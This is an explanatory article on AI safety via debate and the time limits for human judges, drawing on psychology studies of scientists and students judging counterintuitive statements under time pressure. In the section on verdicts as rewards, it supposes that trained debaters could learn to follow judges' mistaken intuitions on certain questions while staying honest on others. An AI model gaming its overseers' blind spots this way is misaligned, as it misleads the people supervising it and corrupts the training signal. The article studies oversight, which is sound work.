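# Time limits and deliberation conditions for human judges of AI debates

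## What a debate judge does and where time limits enter

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training and supervising AI systems that know more than their overseers. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a human judge who could not settle the question alone decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Researchers class it under scalable oversight, the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback during training when human judges have limited skills and time (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, 2025).

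Psychologists have found that even people trained in science become slower and less accurate under time pressure when the scientific answer conflicts with an everyday intuition. Debate judges also face such questions, often with less training. Whether they need more time, a less demanding task, or a compulsory check before they give a verdict depends on what a judge does in a debate and on what cuts the judge's thinking short.

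### The protocol

In the simplest version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Only one debater can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, a debater who lies can expect the opponent to find the flaw and show it to the judge, so both debaters do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical one that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

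"AI safety via debate" uses a running example in which two debaters, Alice and Bob, answer a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows this single line of objection and reply, without covering the beaches or the February weather. If both debaters are strong, their choice of this line is evidence that the other lines would not have changed the result.

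This keeps the judge's share of the work small. Irving and colleagues illustrate the point with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory they take to solve. In their analogy, the judge is an algorithm that can do only a modest amount of computation (polynomial time). It can solve the problems in a class called P on its own, but by judging a debate between perfect players it can solve any problem in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe to be much larger.

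For example, suppose the question is how many primes there are up to a billion. Alice gives a count for the whole range and one for the lower half, which together imply a count for the upper half. If her total is false, her count for one of the halves must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat this until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which takes about thirty halvings. The judge adds and subtracts along the way and checks that one number at the end.

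This shortcut works only if the judge gets the last step right. That step is mechanical with primes, but when a human judges a question in plain language, it may be a true claim that feels false.

Researchers who test debate with people usually assign the sides in advance. An honest debater argues for the answer the experimenters know to be correct and a dishonest debater argues for an incorrect one, so the experimenters can count how often judges choose correctly. (In the proposal itself, nobody has to lie, and both debaters may give the same answer.) Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues unopposed for an answer that may be wrong. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used both conditions in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* and asked judges for probabilities, so that a judge who had learned little from a debate could express low confidence.

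### The verdict as an answer and as a reward

A judge's verdict answers the question at hand and determines which debater the training process rewards. In the loop Buhl and colleagues describe, two systems debate, a human judges, each system receives its reward, and reinforcement learning makes the rewarded behaviour more frequent. In the 2018 design, the trained system can answer without a debate or a judge, so whatever the judges taught it carries over to questions that nobody checks.

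Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues propose training a separate model to predict human verdicts and having it judge most debates. Judges' random errors tend to average out in training, but the model still learns errors that all judges make in the same direction, including those produced by a shared intuition.

Let *p* be the probability that the judge sides with the correct answer on some kind of question, and give the winner +1 and the loser −1. The honest debater's expected reward is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, which is 0.6 at *p* = 0.8 and −0.2 at *p* = 0.4. Training favours the wrong answer when *p* is below 0.5. Judges who are right 80 per cent of the time overall may still fall below that level on questions where their intuition misleads them. If debaters can tell which questions these are, they could learn to go along with the judges' intuition on them and be honest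 on the rest.

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, expected a threshold of roughly this kind. They suggest, only as an intuition, that debate corrects the errors of judges above some level of ability and magnifies the errors of judges below it. They add that this level could vary widely from question to question. Buhl and colleagues include the requirement for good enough judges in their safety argument, as an explicit assumption that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough across the questions judges actually see. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues more pessimistically that, for research tasks that are hard to supervise, human approval is no sign that an answer is correct.

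### Clocks, caps and stopping

Three limits can cut a judge's deliberation short, and they need not move together.

The *judging window* is the time a judge has from first seeing the arguments to giving a verdict. It is the limit most like a deadline in a psychology experiment.

The *cap on debaters' words or turns* limits how much material the judge has to consider. Irving and colleagues want short statements partly for safety. A very capable system might manipulate a judge through text alone, but they doubt it could do so in one short sentence, so the opponent should have time to point out the attempt. They also imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. The judge could check every step on its own and still lose track of the overall argument. This is a problem of mental load, the demand a judgement makes on attention and working memory, and it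 would arise even if the judge had unlimited time. But a tight cap can also remove the reply that refutes a lie. Alaska would have won the holiday debate, for example, if it had ended one statement earlier.

A debate could also end when the judge decides to stop, but Irving and colleagues rule this out: "We do not stop when the human thinks they can correctly judge." In the holiday debate, the judge could feel sure of Bali after the opening answers and sure of Alaska after the passport objection, each time unaware of the next point. Their debate ends when a debater resigns because they no longer expect to change the judge's mind. An experimenter who lets judges finish whenever they feel ready gives up that safeguard, and a judge with a strong wrong intuition is likely to feel ready early.

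So unlimited time does little for a judge who stops at the first persuasive statement. A judge with plenty of time may also have only two statements to consider when the one that matters is the third.

Time limits can also affect debaters. In an informal game at OpenAI, one player lied about whether a picture hidden from the judge showed a cat or a dog. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018) explains that the staff usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to make the game fair to the liar, because a detailed lie is hard to construct. Irving and Askell point out that a judge could ruin this game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible. That time limit would help the judge find the truth only because a human liar needs extra time, which Irving and Askell count among the tells that would not carry over to an AI.

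### The rising coin

An intuitive theory is an everyday explanation, formed before schooling, that conflicts with the scientific one. A counterintuitive question is one whose correct answer conflicts with such a theory. A standard example is "If someone throws a coin straight up, which forces act on it while it is still rising, ignoring air resistance?"

Gravity is the only force on the coin after it leaves the hand. It pulls downward with constant strength, so the coin's upward velocity falls steadily (*v* = *v*₀ − *gt*), reaches zero at the top and then turns downward. The coin keeps rising at first because it is already moving, and an object needs a force only to change its motion. The intuitive answer adds an upward force from the throw, which education researchers call an impetus force. In this account, the coin carries the force with it, and the force fades until gravity is stronger.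 In both accounts the coin rises, slows, stops and falls, so a judge cannot choose between them by picturing the throw.

Robertson, Goodhew and colleagues (2021), in *Impetus-Like Reasoning as Continuous with Newtonian Physics*, describe how J. Clement asked university students in introductory mechanics the question. Students often drew an upward arrow on the rising coin, and some labelled it the "force of the throw". In his 1982 results, 75 per cent drew the arrow even after instruction. Carey (1986), in *Cognitive Science and Science Education*, gave her readers a version of the problem and told those who had studied some physics but still had the novice's intuitions not to worry, because keeping those intuitions was part of the phenomenon.

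But not everyone has this intuition. When Robertson, Goodhew and Heron (2022), in *Impetus-Force-Like Drawings May Be Less Common Than You Think*, analysed answers from 644 students who had covered forces in introductory physics courses, they found fewer such arrows than Clement had, and the share varied between samples. They don't know why, but better teaching since the 1990s is one possibility. Anyone running a debate on the coin would therefore have to measure how many judges hold the intuitive theory. Robertson and her co-authors had also argued in 2021 that the intuition conflicts with physics less than it seems to. Some students say that the motion continues because of momentum, which resembles the intuitive idea but fits Newton's physics much better. An honest debater might do better to start from that explanation than to tell the judge that the intuition is simply wrong.

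In a debate about the coin, the dishonest debater says that something must be pushing it up, or it would fall at once. The honest debater asks what could be pushing it after the hand has let go. The dispute narrows, as it is meant to in debate, to one simple claim, that a moving object needs no force to keep it moving. The judge's intuition is that this claim is false, which helps the dishonest debater. Irving and colleagues (2018) discuss this difficulty as belief bias, the tendency to evaluate an argument by one's prior beliefs instead of its logic, and ask whether any reply will work when the judge already believes the false opening statement. The reply may rest on premises that both debaters accept and the judge does not. The coin is a realistic example, since OpenAI's early debates between people mainly used simple but counterintuitive physics questions, according to Michael and colleagues.

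### From hurried scientists to hurried judges

The inference under test is that debate judges need slow conditions because they will face counterintuitive questions, and people trained in science make more errors on such questions when they have to answer fast. Slow conditions are a longer judging window, a lighter mental load, or a verification step, meaning a check of some claim against something other than the debaters' word.

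Several groups already treat attention and time as problems for oversight. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, lists limited attention, cognitive biases and reasoning flaws in its *Cognitive Science* research agenda among the reasons why human judgements introduce systematic error into training. The institute also raises attention as a problem for auditors who must catch a rare failure in a stream of almost entirely harmless material. It poses as an open question whether more time to reflect helps or hurts, given how much less training data slower raters produce. In a hundred hours, judges can give 600 verdicts at ten minutes each or 200 at thirty, so the slower verdicts have to be considerably better to justify the extra time. The institute also cites work suggesting that very hard choices, like very easy ones, are best made quickly.

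Institute staff and their collaborators make similar points elsewhere. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, name "limited attention and throughput" as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision. In a workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, the same two researchers and others warn that people who settle for a good-enough option stop searching early, which distorts the feedback developers train on. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) come close to stating the premise in the introduction to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, where they write that the limits of human cognition under time pressure contribute to errors that training then builds into the AI system. They do not test this claim; their study, with 35,613 judgements from 416 raters, is about combining human and AI answers.

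The inference also assumes that judges resemble the people in the psychology experiments. Those people had learned the science, so they had a correct answer to recall. A debate judge may never have learned it, since debate is meant for questions beyond the judge's own knowledge, and someone who knows no mechanics can't recall the answer however much time they have. But the honest debater gives the judge the scientific answer and the reasons for it, which no one does in a speeded test. Extra time could therefore be more useful in a debate than in the laboratory, or less useful.

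Applying these results to debate judges also assumes that time limits have the same effect over minutes as over seconds. The speeded tests ask for a response to a single statement within seconds, whereas a judge has a whole exchange to read. If intuition delays a trained person's response by a fraction of a second, any window long enough for reading the transcript already covers the delay, and a hurried judge's errors would need another cause, such as skimming.

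For extra time to help, judges must also spend it on checking. They could instead spend it rereading the more fluent debater or finding reasons for their first impression. In 2018, Irving and colleagues cited two studies that found that time pressure influenced belief bias and a third that did not. Shi and colleagues recorded how long their raters took on each item and report that substantial increases in completion time did not consistently come with gains in accuracy. Their comparison is observational and their raters were not judging debates, so it cannot show that extra time is useless to a judge, but it is a reason not to assume that people given more time will use it to check.

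## What speeded tests of scientists and students found

The evidence on trained people and counterintuitive questions comes mostly from quick true-or-false tests. Participants read a short statement on a screen and press one key if it is scientifically correct and another if it isn't. Some experimenters set a deadline and others only ask people to hurry, but both are speeded conditions. Most of these studies have no unhurried group for comparison. Participants hurry through every statement, and the researchers compare statements where intuition leads to the right answer with statements where it leads to the wrong one.

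### A matched pair and its conflict cost

"Rocks are composed of matter" and "Air is composed of matter" are both true and have the same form and length. Young children tend to think of matter as whatever they can see or hold, so under their intuitive theory the statement about rocks is true and the one about air is false. If learning the science had replaced that theory, adults should find the two statements equally easy to judge. More errors or slower answers on the statement about air suggest that the old theory still interferes.

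Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, wrote 200 statements on this pattern, four for each of fifty ideas. The set for matter also has two false statements. "Numbers are composed of matter" is false under both the scientific and the intuitive theory. They scored "Fire is composed of matter" as scientifically false but intuitively true. Half of the statements are true, so a participant who always pressed the same key would do no better than chance.

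The conflict cost is the difference between the two kinds of statement, and it has two parts:

- accuracy cost = share correct on matched statements − share correct on counterintuitive statements
- time cost = mean time on counterintuitive statements − mean time on matched statements

Students got 90 per cent of the matched statements about matter right, taking 3.25 seconds, and 61 per cent of the counterintuitive ones, taking 3.65 seconds. They were therefore 29 percentage points less accurate and 0.40 seconds slower on the counterintuitive statements. Each figure is an average over ten statements and all the students, because a single person's time on a single pair is too noisy to use.

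### How students did

The participants were 65 undergraduates, nine of them majoring in a natural science. They had no fixed deadline but were told to be as quick as possible without sacrificing accuracy, and they took about four seconds per statement. Averaged over ten subjects, from astronomy to waves, they got 84 per cent of the matched statements right and 63 per cent of the counterintuitive ones. They were less accurate on the counterintuitive statements in all ten subjects and reliably slower in eight.

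Shtulman and Valcarcel published a larger version in 2012, with 150 students according to *Scientific American*. Shtulman and Harrington (2016) report in *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan* that a conflict appeared for 86 per cent of the fifty ideas, and that nearly every student showed the effect.

The averages hide large differences between scientific topics. In the 2011 study, students got only 47 per cent of the counterintuitive statements about evolution right, and 50 per cent of those about mechanics, the topic of the rising coin example, which is about what they would have scored by guessing. Either they knew the science and made mistakes, or they had never accepted it. Shtulman and Valcarcel acknowledge that many school students never give up the intuitive theory in these two topics.

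But they doubt that the students were simply answering from intuition, because someone who does that has no conflict to resolve and should answer without delay. In their text, they report a longer average delay for subjects that people learn late, such as evolution and mechanics (507 milliseconds), than for those they learn early (375 milliseconds). The subject-by-subject figures in the same paper do not support this. They average about 300 milliseconds for the late subjects, with some of the shortest delays in evolution and mechanics. By the same reasoning, these figures suggest that many students may have been answering from the only theory they held.

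After each answer the students also rated their certainty, most often as "100% certain". They got about a quarter of all answers wrong. Shtulman and Valcarcel did not break the ratings down by type of statement, so readers can't tell how many of the wrong answers were given confidently. That number would be relevant to debates in which judges may stop reading whenever they feel ready.

### How professional scientists did

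Allaire-Duquette, Brault Foisy and colleagues (2021), in *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics*, tested 25 people with doctorates in physics, most of them university professors, inside a brain scanner. Each person judged 64 statements about physics and 64 about biology. They had at most ten seconds per statement and were told to be both fast and accurate. One matched pair was "a campfire contains thermal energy" and "an ice cube contains thermal energy". Both are true, since thermal energy comes from the movement of atoms and the atoms in ice move too, but people intuitively think that only hot things have thermal energy.

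In physics, they judged 96.3 per cent of the matched statements correctly and 80.6 per cent of the counterintuitive ones. There were 32 statements of each kind, so they made about one mistake on the matched statements and six on the counterintuitive ones. They took 3.54 seconds on the matched statements and 4.18 seconds on the counterintuitive ones. In biology, where they had less training, they scored 89.6 per cent on the matched statements and 76.4 per cent on the counterintuitive ones.

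Even on the counterintuitive physics statements, the physicists used less than half of the ten seconds on average, so the deadline itself probably forced few of their errors. They may have made errors because they were told to be quick, or because they felt sure of their answers. The study could not show which, because it had no unhurried condition.

Shtulman and Harrington compared age groups and occupations by giving the statements from the 2012 study to 104 undergraduates and 48 adults aged 50 to 87, including ten science professors and eleven humanities professors. Again, participants had no fixed deadline.

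| Group | Accuracy cost (percentage points) | Time cost (seconds) | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 undergraduates | 21 | 0.34 | Shtulman and Valcarcel |
| 104 undergraduates | 18 | 0.36 | Shtulman and Harrington |
| 27 older adults who were not professors | 20 | 0.72 | Shtulman and Harrington |
| 11 humanities professors | 13 | 0.82 | Shtulman and Harrington |
| 10 science professors | 9 | 0.46 | Shtulman and Harrington |
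| 25 physicists, on physics | 16 | 0.64 | Allaire-Duquette and colleagues |
| 25 physicists, on biology | 13 | 0.27 | Allaire-Duquette and colleagues |

(The first row averages the subject-by-subject figures. The physicists judged a different set of statements, so their costs are not comparable with the professors'.)

Shtulman and Harrington conclude that scientists are no more immune to the conflict than other people. This conclusion is fair for speed, since the delays did not differ reliably between the three older groups, although ten professors are too few to show that the delays are equal. It is too strong for accuracy, because the conflict lowered the science professors' accuracy by less than half as much as it lowered that of the older adults who were not professors. The professors were also the fastest group overall. They came from six departments, including psychology and kinesiology,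 so most of the statements were outside their specialities.

Goldberg and Thompson-Schill (2009), in *Developmental “Roots” in Mature Biological Knowledge*, asked undergraduates and then biology professors to decide quickly whether things were alive. Young children tend to say that moving things are alive and that plants are not. The undergraduates were slower and less accurate with plants than with animals, and with moving things than with still ones. In an earlier version of the test, *Does Adult Category Verification Reflect Child-like Concepts?* (2001), Goldberg found that students were more than 50 milliseconds slower and almost ten percentage points less accurate with plants than with animals.

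According to the abstract of *Developmental “Roots” in Mature Biological Knowledge*, the professors had less trouble with plants than the students did, but still had more trouble with plants than with animals. They did no better than the students with nonliving things.

Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013) come closest to testing the effect of time pressure itself, because they collected judgements both with and without it. They asked people to judge purpose-based explanations of nature, such as "the sun makes light so that plants can photosynthesize." According to Shtulman and Harrington, hurried college-educated adults tended to accept explanations that they would not accept when they had time. Professional physicists also accepted some of these explanations when they had to answer fast.

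There is also some evidence on the rising coin. Allaire-Duquette and colleagues cite Kozhevnikov and Hegarty (2001), who found that physicists still showed the intuition that motion needs a continuing force, even though their knowledge agreed with Newton's laws. Cognition and Culture's *How persistent are intuitive (erroneous) beliefs?* describes an experiment in which people had to recall where an object had been when it vanished. They typically remembered it as further along than it had been, on a path that fits the impetus theory better than Newton's laws.

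### Slower, wrong, or back to the old theory

The physicists got four out of five of the counterintuitive statements right. Someone who answered entirely from the intuitive theory would get them all wrong, so these results don't mean that scientists return to childhood physics when they hurry.

A simple model uses the drop in accuracy from matched to counterintuitive statements to estimate how often people answer from intuition. Suppose a person answers a share *q* of the statements from intuition and the rest from scientific knowledge, with accuracy *s* on the rest. Intuition is right on matched statements, so total accuracy there is *q* + (1 − *q*)*s*, and wrong on counterintuitive statements, so total accuracy there is (1 − *q*)*s*. The difference is *q*, so the drop in accuracy equals the share of answers that come from intuition. This share is 0.157, or about one in six, for the physicists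 on physics, and about one in five for the students in 2011. The model assumes that scientific knowledge is equally good on both kinds of statement. If people know less about the counterintuitive ones, which seems likely for students, the true share is lower.

If judges chose the correct answer in debates at the physicists' rate, the honest debater's expected reward would be 2 × 0.806 − 1, or about 0.61. At the students' rate on evolution, the reward would be −0.06, and training would slightly favour the wrong answer. Both rates come from people who heard no arguments, so they are only starting points for estimating a judge's accuracy.

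People can also be slower without being wrong. Young and Shtulman (2020), in *How Children’s Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding*, describe studies in which adults judged whether a wooden ball or a lead ball was more likely to float. They chose the wooden ball when the two were the same size, and also when it was the larger one, but the second choice took longer, apparently because bigger things seem heavier and so more likely to sink. A judge who was slowed in this way would still give the right verdict.

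Popular accounts tend to omit this distinction. The professors were slower and made more errors on plants when they had to answer quickly, which does not show that they think plants are like artifacts. Yet Scientific American's *Don't Know Much Biology* told readers that a lifetime of advanced scientific training did not overcome the tendency to view plants as artifacts.

### The coexistence account

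Most of these researchers explain the conflict cost by coexistence, the view that the intuitive theory stays in memory alongside the scientific one after a person learns the science. The intuitive answer often comes to mind first, and the person has to inhibit it to give the scientific one. Inhibiting it takes time, which explains the delay, and sometimes fails, which explains the errors. The older view, that the new theory replaces the old one, predicts no conflict cost for people who have learned the science properly. Potvin (2017), in *The coexistence claim and its possible implications for success in teaching*, concludes that teachers should "stop the war on misconceptions".

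Some of the best evidence that childhood theories persist in adults comes from patients with Alzheimer's disease. Shtulman and Harrington recount that Zaitchik and Solomon (2008) asked these patients what it means for something to be alive. The patients were more likely to mention movement than eating, breathing or growing, and they tended to judge the sun alive and trees not alive. Healthy people of the same age did neither. The patients did not have the same trouble with physical reasoning tasks that made similar demands, so general decline does not obviously explain the errors. They had presumably known for most of their lives that trees are alive, which suggests that the childhood theory had persisted alongside that knowledge. Young and Shtulman add that the patients made these mistakes even with ample time to respond.

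Brain imaging is weaker evidence than it looks. Allaire-Duquette and colleagues found that several frontal regions, including the inferior and middle frontal gyri, were more active when the physicists judged counterintuitive statements. Other studies associate these two gyri with inhibition. *Priming Counterintuitive Scientific Ideas* lists similar results from other imaging studies.

But the same regions are active in other mental tasks, such as holding information in working memory. Inferring inhibition from activity in these regions is a reverse inference, and Allaire-Duquette and colleagues ask readers to treat theirs with considerable caution. They also used a more lenient statistical threshold than methodologists generally recommend, which makes it harder to say exactly where the activity was.

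They expected counterintuitive statements in both subjects to produce more activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region associated with detecting errors and conflict, but found this only in biology. They suggest that the physicists felt less sure of their answers about biology. They leave open whether expertise weakens the intuitive idea, makes inhibition more efficient, or gives physicists a scientific intuition that competes with the everyday one, and their data cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

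### Other explanations for the cost

The researchers controlled for obvious differences that could make the counterintuitive statements harder or less familiar. In the physics study, the two kinds of statement averaged 8.8 and 8.9 words, had the same number of syllables and were equally readable. Goldberg matched his animals and plants for word frequency, length and syllables and still found the gap, so word rarity alone does not explain it.

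Matching the words does not make the claims equally familiar, though. People often hear that campfires are hot but seldom hear about the thermal energy of ice cubes. A better control would be statements that are just as unfamiliar but agree with intuition, and none of these studies has a set of them. The problem is clear with fractions, where "1/13 is greater than 1/30" takes longer to judge than "12/13 is greater than 1/13" even for someone with no misconceptions about fractions. Fractions had the largest slowdown of the ten subjects, at 2.11 seconds for the older adults in Shtulman and Harrington's study, compared with 0.69 seconds on average.

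If the delay on conflicting statements came only from unfamiliarity, practice should shorten it. Shtulman and Harrington's older adults had lived with the science for decades longer than the undergraduates, yet their delay was about twice as long. Part of this difference is due to general slowing with age. As a share of the time each group took on matched statements, the delay was about 16 per cent for the older group and 10 per cent for the younger. That gap is smaller, but it still gives no sign that the conflict fades with age.

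Some errors could also come from the wording. Shtulman and Valcarcel count "Being cold can make a person sick" as false because germs cause colds, but a doctor might think of hypothermia. They also count "Fire is composed of matter" as false, although a flame consists largely of hot gas. A scientist may pause over such a statement, or give the "wrong" answer, because they know more than the test allows for. Shtulman and Valcarcel class "Sound travels through foam" as false on both theories, but sound does pass through foam, only more weakly. This item would lower the scores on matched statements, and so narrow the gap between them and the other statements rather than widen it.

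The explanations that Kelemen and her co-authors used raise a similar doubt. Stern, Delaval and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit associations of teleology and essentialism concepts with genetics concepts*, point out that biologists may legitimately say that a trait exists for a purpose if natural selection favoured it for that reason. This does not apply to the sun, which was not selected for making light. But a hurried reader could take "so that" in the sentence about the sun to mean "with the result that", and accept the sentence without believing that the sun has a purpose.

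A trade-off between speed and accuracy cannot by itself explain why students and scientists were both slower and less accurate on counterintuitive statements. Such a trade-off would make them faster and less accurate, or slower and more accurate. A general difficulty with rejecting statements is not a full explanation either, since Shtulman and Harrington found a delay for true statements (0.55 seconds) as well as false ones (0.40 seconds). A trade-off might explain why the physicists were faster but less accurate in biology than in physics. It could also affect how many errors people make overall, since the instructions pressed them to be quick. Testing whether they would correct those errors with more time requires an experiment that varies the time allowed.

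Lack of knowledge is also a serious possible explanation for the students' results in mechanics and evolution, but a weak one for the physicists' results in physics. The physicists got nearly all the matched statements right and presumably knew the science behind the rest. In three experiments, Barlev found a similar pattern among Christian believers, who were slower and less accurate on statements where doctrine conflicts with intuitions about people, such as "all beliefs God has are true". The believers almost certainly knew that doctrine. This suggests that people are slower and less accurate when something they have learned conflicts with an earlier intuition, whether or not it is science.

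Even if old ideas survive, they may not form a theory. Some education researchers think that everyday beliefs about nature are separate fragments. On that view, a person who says that coats produce heat has one false belief about coats, with no wider theory of heat behind it. Shtulman and Harrington prefer the theory-based reading because the delay appeared for at least four of the five ideas in every subject, and because even scientists showed it. The point about scientists is less convincing, since an expert can keep a stray false belief as easily as anyone. If intuitions form theories, experimenters could test debate judges on a few questions about heat and predict where else they will go wrong, whereas if intuitions are fragments, each question needs its own check.

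### Other groups and the effect of a short lesson

Many other groups have also been slower and less accurate on counterintuitive scientific statements. Young and Shtulman list high school students, science undergraduates, high school science teachers and elderly adults. In their own study, 142 children aged 5 to 12 were tested on statements about life and matter and were 18.5 percentage points less accurate on the counterintuitive ones. Much of this work comes from a few research groups using similar statements, so several studies could share the same weaknesses in their materials.

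Young and Shtulman also gave each child a tutorial of about seven minutes on either life or matter. It explained the scientific idea and then rebutted the common misconception, using examples such as moss, which is alive but doesn't move. Afterwards the children were 9.4 points more accurate on counterintuitive statements in the subject they had studied. Their accuracy on such statements in the other subject stayed about the same, so practice with the test does not explain the gain. The gain was larger for children who did better on trick questions, which require rejecting the first answer that comes to mind.

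Young and Shtulman had earlier found that similar tutorials for adults closed the gap in accuracy but not the gap in speed. The intuitive answer apparently still came to mind, but people rejected it more often. Shtulman and Young return to the effects of instruction and context in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, using pairs of statements such as "bricks have weight" and "bubbles have weight".

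The tutorials improved accuracy even though the test that followed was still speeded, which may be the most encouraging result in this literature for debate judges. A good honest debater does much of what the tutorials did, explaining the scientific idea and then showing where the intuitive one fails. But no one argued the other side in the tutorials, and a dishonest debater would give the judge examples that seem to support the intuition.

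## When more time corrects an intuitive error

Most of the speeded tests had no unhurried group, so the evidence on extra time comes mainly from other experiments. These used logic puzzles, news headlines and medical questions instead of statements about science. Extra time usually helped, by up to about 24 percentage points, but sometimes made no difference.

### What a deadline interrupts

The usual explanation comes from dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, effortless kind and a slow kind that takes up working memory. In the most influential version of the theory, which Bago and De Neys (2017) describe in *Fast logic?*, fast thinking supplies an answer by default and slow thinking may then correct it. If a deadline comes before slow thinking can correct the first answer, that answer stands.

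In one of their problems, a person drawn at random from a group of 995 engineers and 5 boxers is described as strong. The task is to judge whether the person is more likely to be an engineer or a boxer. An engineer is more likely, because even if boxers were twenty times as likely as engineers to fit the description, the odds would still be about ten to one on an engineer. Someone in a hurry may answer "boxer" because the word "strong" fits the stereotype.

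In the coin debate, the honest debater asks what could be pushing the coin. This question may remind the judge of other things that keep moving without a push, such as a puck sliding across ice. A short judging window can end before the judge reads the question or thinks of the puck.

### A simple model of the judging window

The model below is an illustration, and its numbers do not come from data on judges. It represents the judge's belief as a number that is positive when the judge favours the correct answer and negative when the judge favours the intuitive one. The belief starts at −*b* because of the intuitive theory. Reading and thinking then change it by an average of *v* per unit of time, where a positive *v* means movement towards the correct answer. The movement is uneven, since one paragraph may persuade the judge and the next confuse them, and *s* measures this random variation.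 When the window closes at time *T*, the judge chooses the answer that the belief then favours.

By then the average belief is *vT* − *b*, and the random spread around it is *s*√*T*. (Random ups and downs partly cancel, so the spread grows with the square root of time.) The probability of a correct verdict is therefore

P(correct) = Φ((*vT* − *b*)/(*s*√*T*))

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. With *b* = *s* = 1, *v* = 0.5 and *T* = 4, for example, the belief has moved two units from its starting point of −1, so its average is +1. The spread is 2, which puts the average half a standard deviation above zero, and Φ(0.5) is 0.69.

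| What reading and thinking do | *T* = 1 | *T* = 4 | *T* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the truth (*v* = 0.5) | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Favour neither answer (*v* = 0) | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Favour the intuitive answer (*v* = −0.5) | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

In the top row, the judge goes from usually wrong to nearly always right as the window lengthens. The honest debater's expected reward, 2*p* − 1, rises from −0.38 to 0.38 and then to 0.92. It passes zero when *T* = *b*/*v*, which is 2 here. Doubling the strength of the intuition or halving the persuasiveness of the honest case therefore doubles the time the judge needs before training favours honesty.

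Accuracy also rises in the middle row, although the judge learns nothing. Random variation gradually outweighs the judge's initial leaning, and the verdict comes closer to a coin toss. Accuracy never exceeds 0.5, so the dishonest debater keeps the advantage however long the window is. An experimenter who saw accuracy nearly double from 0.16 to 0.31 could easily mistake this for learning.

In the bottom row, accuracy peaks at about 0.08 when *T* = 2 and then falls, because the judge keeps finding more support for the wrong answer. Averaging over many questions can hide this fall. If half the questions have *v* = 0.5 and half have *v* = −0.5, average accuracy rises from 0.19 to 0.38 to 0.49 as the window lengthens, while accuracy on the *v* = −0.5 questions drops to 0.01.

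The model also assumes that judges use the whole window, but many will stop once they feel sure. Psychologists describe such decisions with the diffusion decision model, in which a person answers as soon as the accumulated evidence reaches the threshold for one of two answers. Trueblood, Holmes and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes*, used it to separate a person's caution (how much evidence they want before answering) from their initial bias and from how fast they take in information. They asked 37 undergraduates and 19 pathologists to pick out leukaemia cells in photographs, with either one or five seconds per image. The pathologists tended to tell the cells apart better, but both groups became less cautious under time pressure.

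For a judge who stops at *a* units on either side of zero, the chance of stopping at the correct answer is

P(correct) = (1 − e^(−2*v*(*a* − *b*)/*s*²)) / (1 − e^(−4*va*/*s*²))

With *b* = *s* = 1 and *v* = 0.5 again, this gives 0.41 for *a* = 1.5, 0.64 for *a* = 2 and 0.95 for *a* = 4. The formula does not include the time available, so a longer window helps such a judge only if it makes them more cautious or if the shorter one would have ended before they decided.

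### An expert's memory and a judge's transcript

In both versions of the model, more time reliably helps only if what the judge reads and thinks favours the truth. That is a reasonable assumption for the physicists in the speeded tests. They know that ice contains thermal energy and why, so another second gives them a chance to remember it.

A lay judge has to get the scientific answer from the debate, so *v* depends on how well the honest debater explains the point, whether the judge can follow, and how good the reply is. It could be well above zero in one debate and below zero in the next. This is the main reason a result about hurried scientists does not apply directly to hurried judges.

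In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021) showed mammograms to 27 radiologists and 23 undergraduates, either for half a second or for as long as the viewer liked, and asked how likely it was that the woman had cancer or would soon develop it. The radiologists did better than chance even after half a second. The students, who had seen only a short slide presentation on mammograms, did not consistently improve when they had unlimited time.

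But unlimited viewing did not consistently help the radiologists either, probably because the instructions asked everyone for a first impression and told them not to search the image. Experts do benefit from more time when they can search. Raat and colleagues cite earlier work in which experts' *d*′, a measure of how well they told normal images from abnormal ones, was about 1 after a quarter of a second and 1.9 with free viewing. For an unbiased viewer with equal numbers of each, those values correspond to about 69 and 83 per cent correct.

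People without the knowledge can gain even more when they have a good source to read. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, participants answered 16 clinical questions, first unaided and then with a search system for medical literature. Without the system, they got 34 per cent right, about what guessing would give with three possible answers per question. The experimenters varied the time pressure on the search.

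| Time pressure during the search | Correct before searching | Correct after searching |
|---|---|---|
| High | 30.7% | 41.0% |
| Medium | 35.4% | 54.9% |
| Low | 36.1% | 64.7% |

The difference of almost 24 points between high and low pressure is the largest effect of time in any of these experiments. It makes sense that time matters most here, because a participant who runs out of it hasn't yet found the answer, whereas a hurried expert already has the answer in memory. A lay judge reading a debate is in a similar position to the participants. However, the literature the participants searched contained no opponent trying to mislead them, so the result is better evidence about the effect time can have when *v* is positive than about how often *v* will be positive in a debate.

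### First answers and second thoughts

Some psychologists measure the effect of reflection with a two-response method, in which people give the first answer that comes to mind, then see the problem again and take as long as they like to give a final answer. If slow thinking is what corrects intuitive errors, most people whose final answer is right should have given a wrong answer first.

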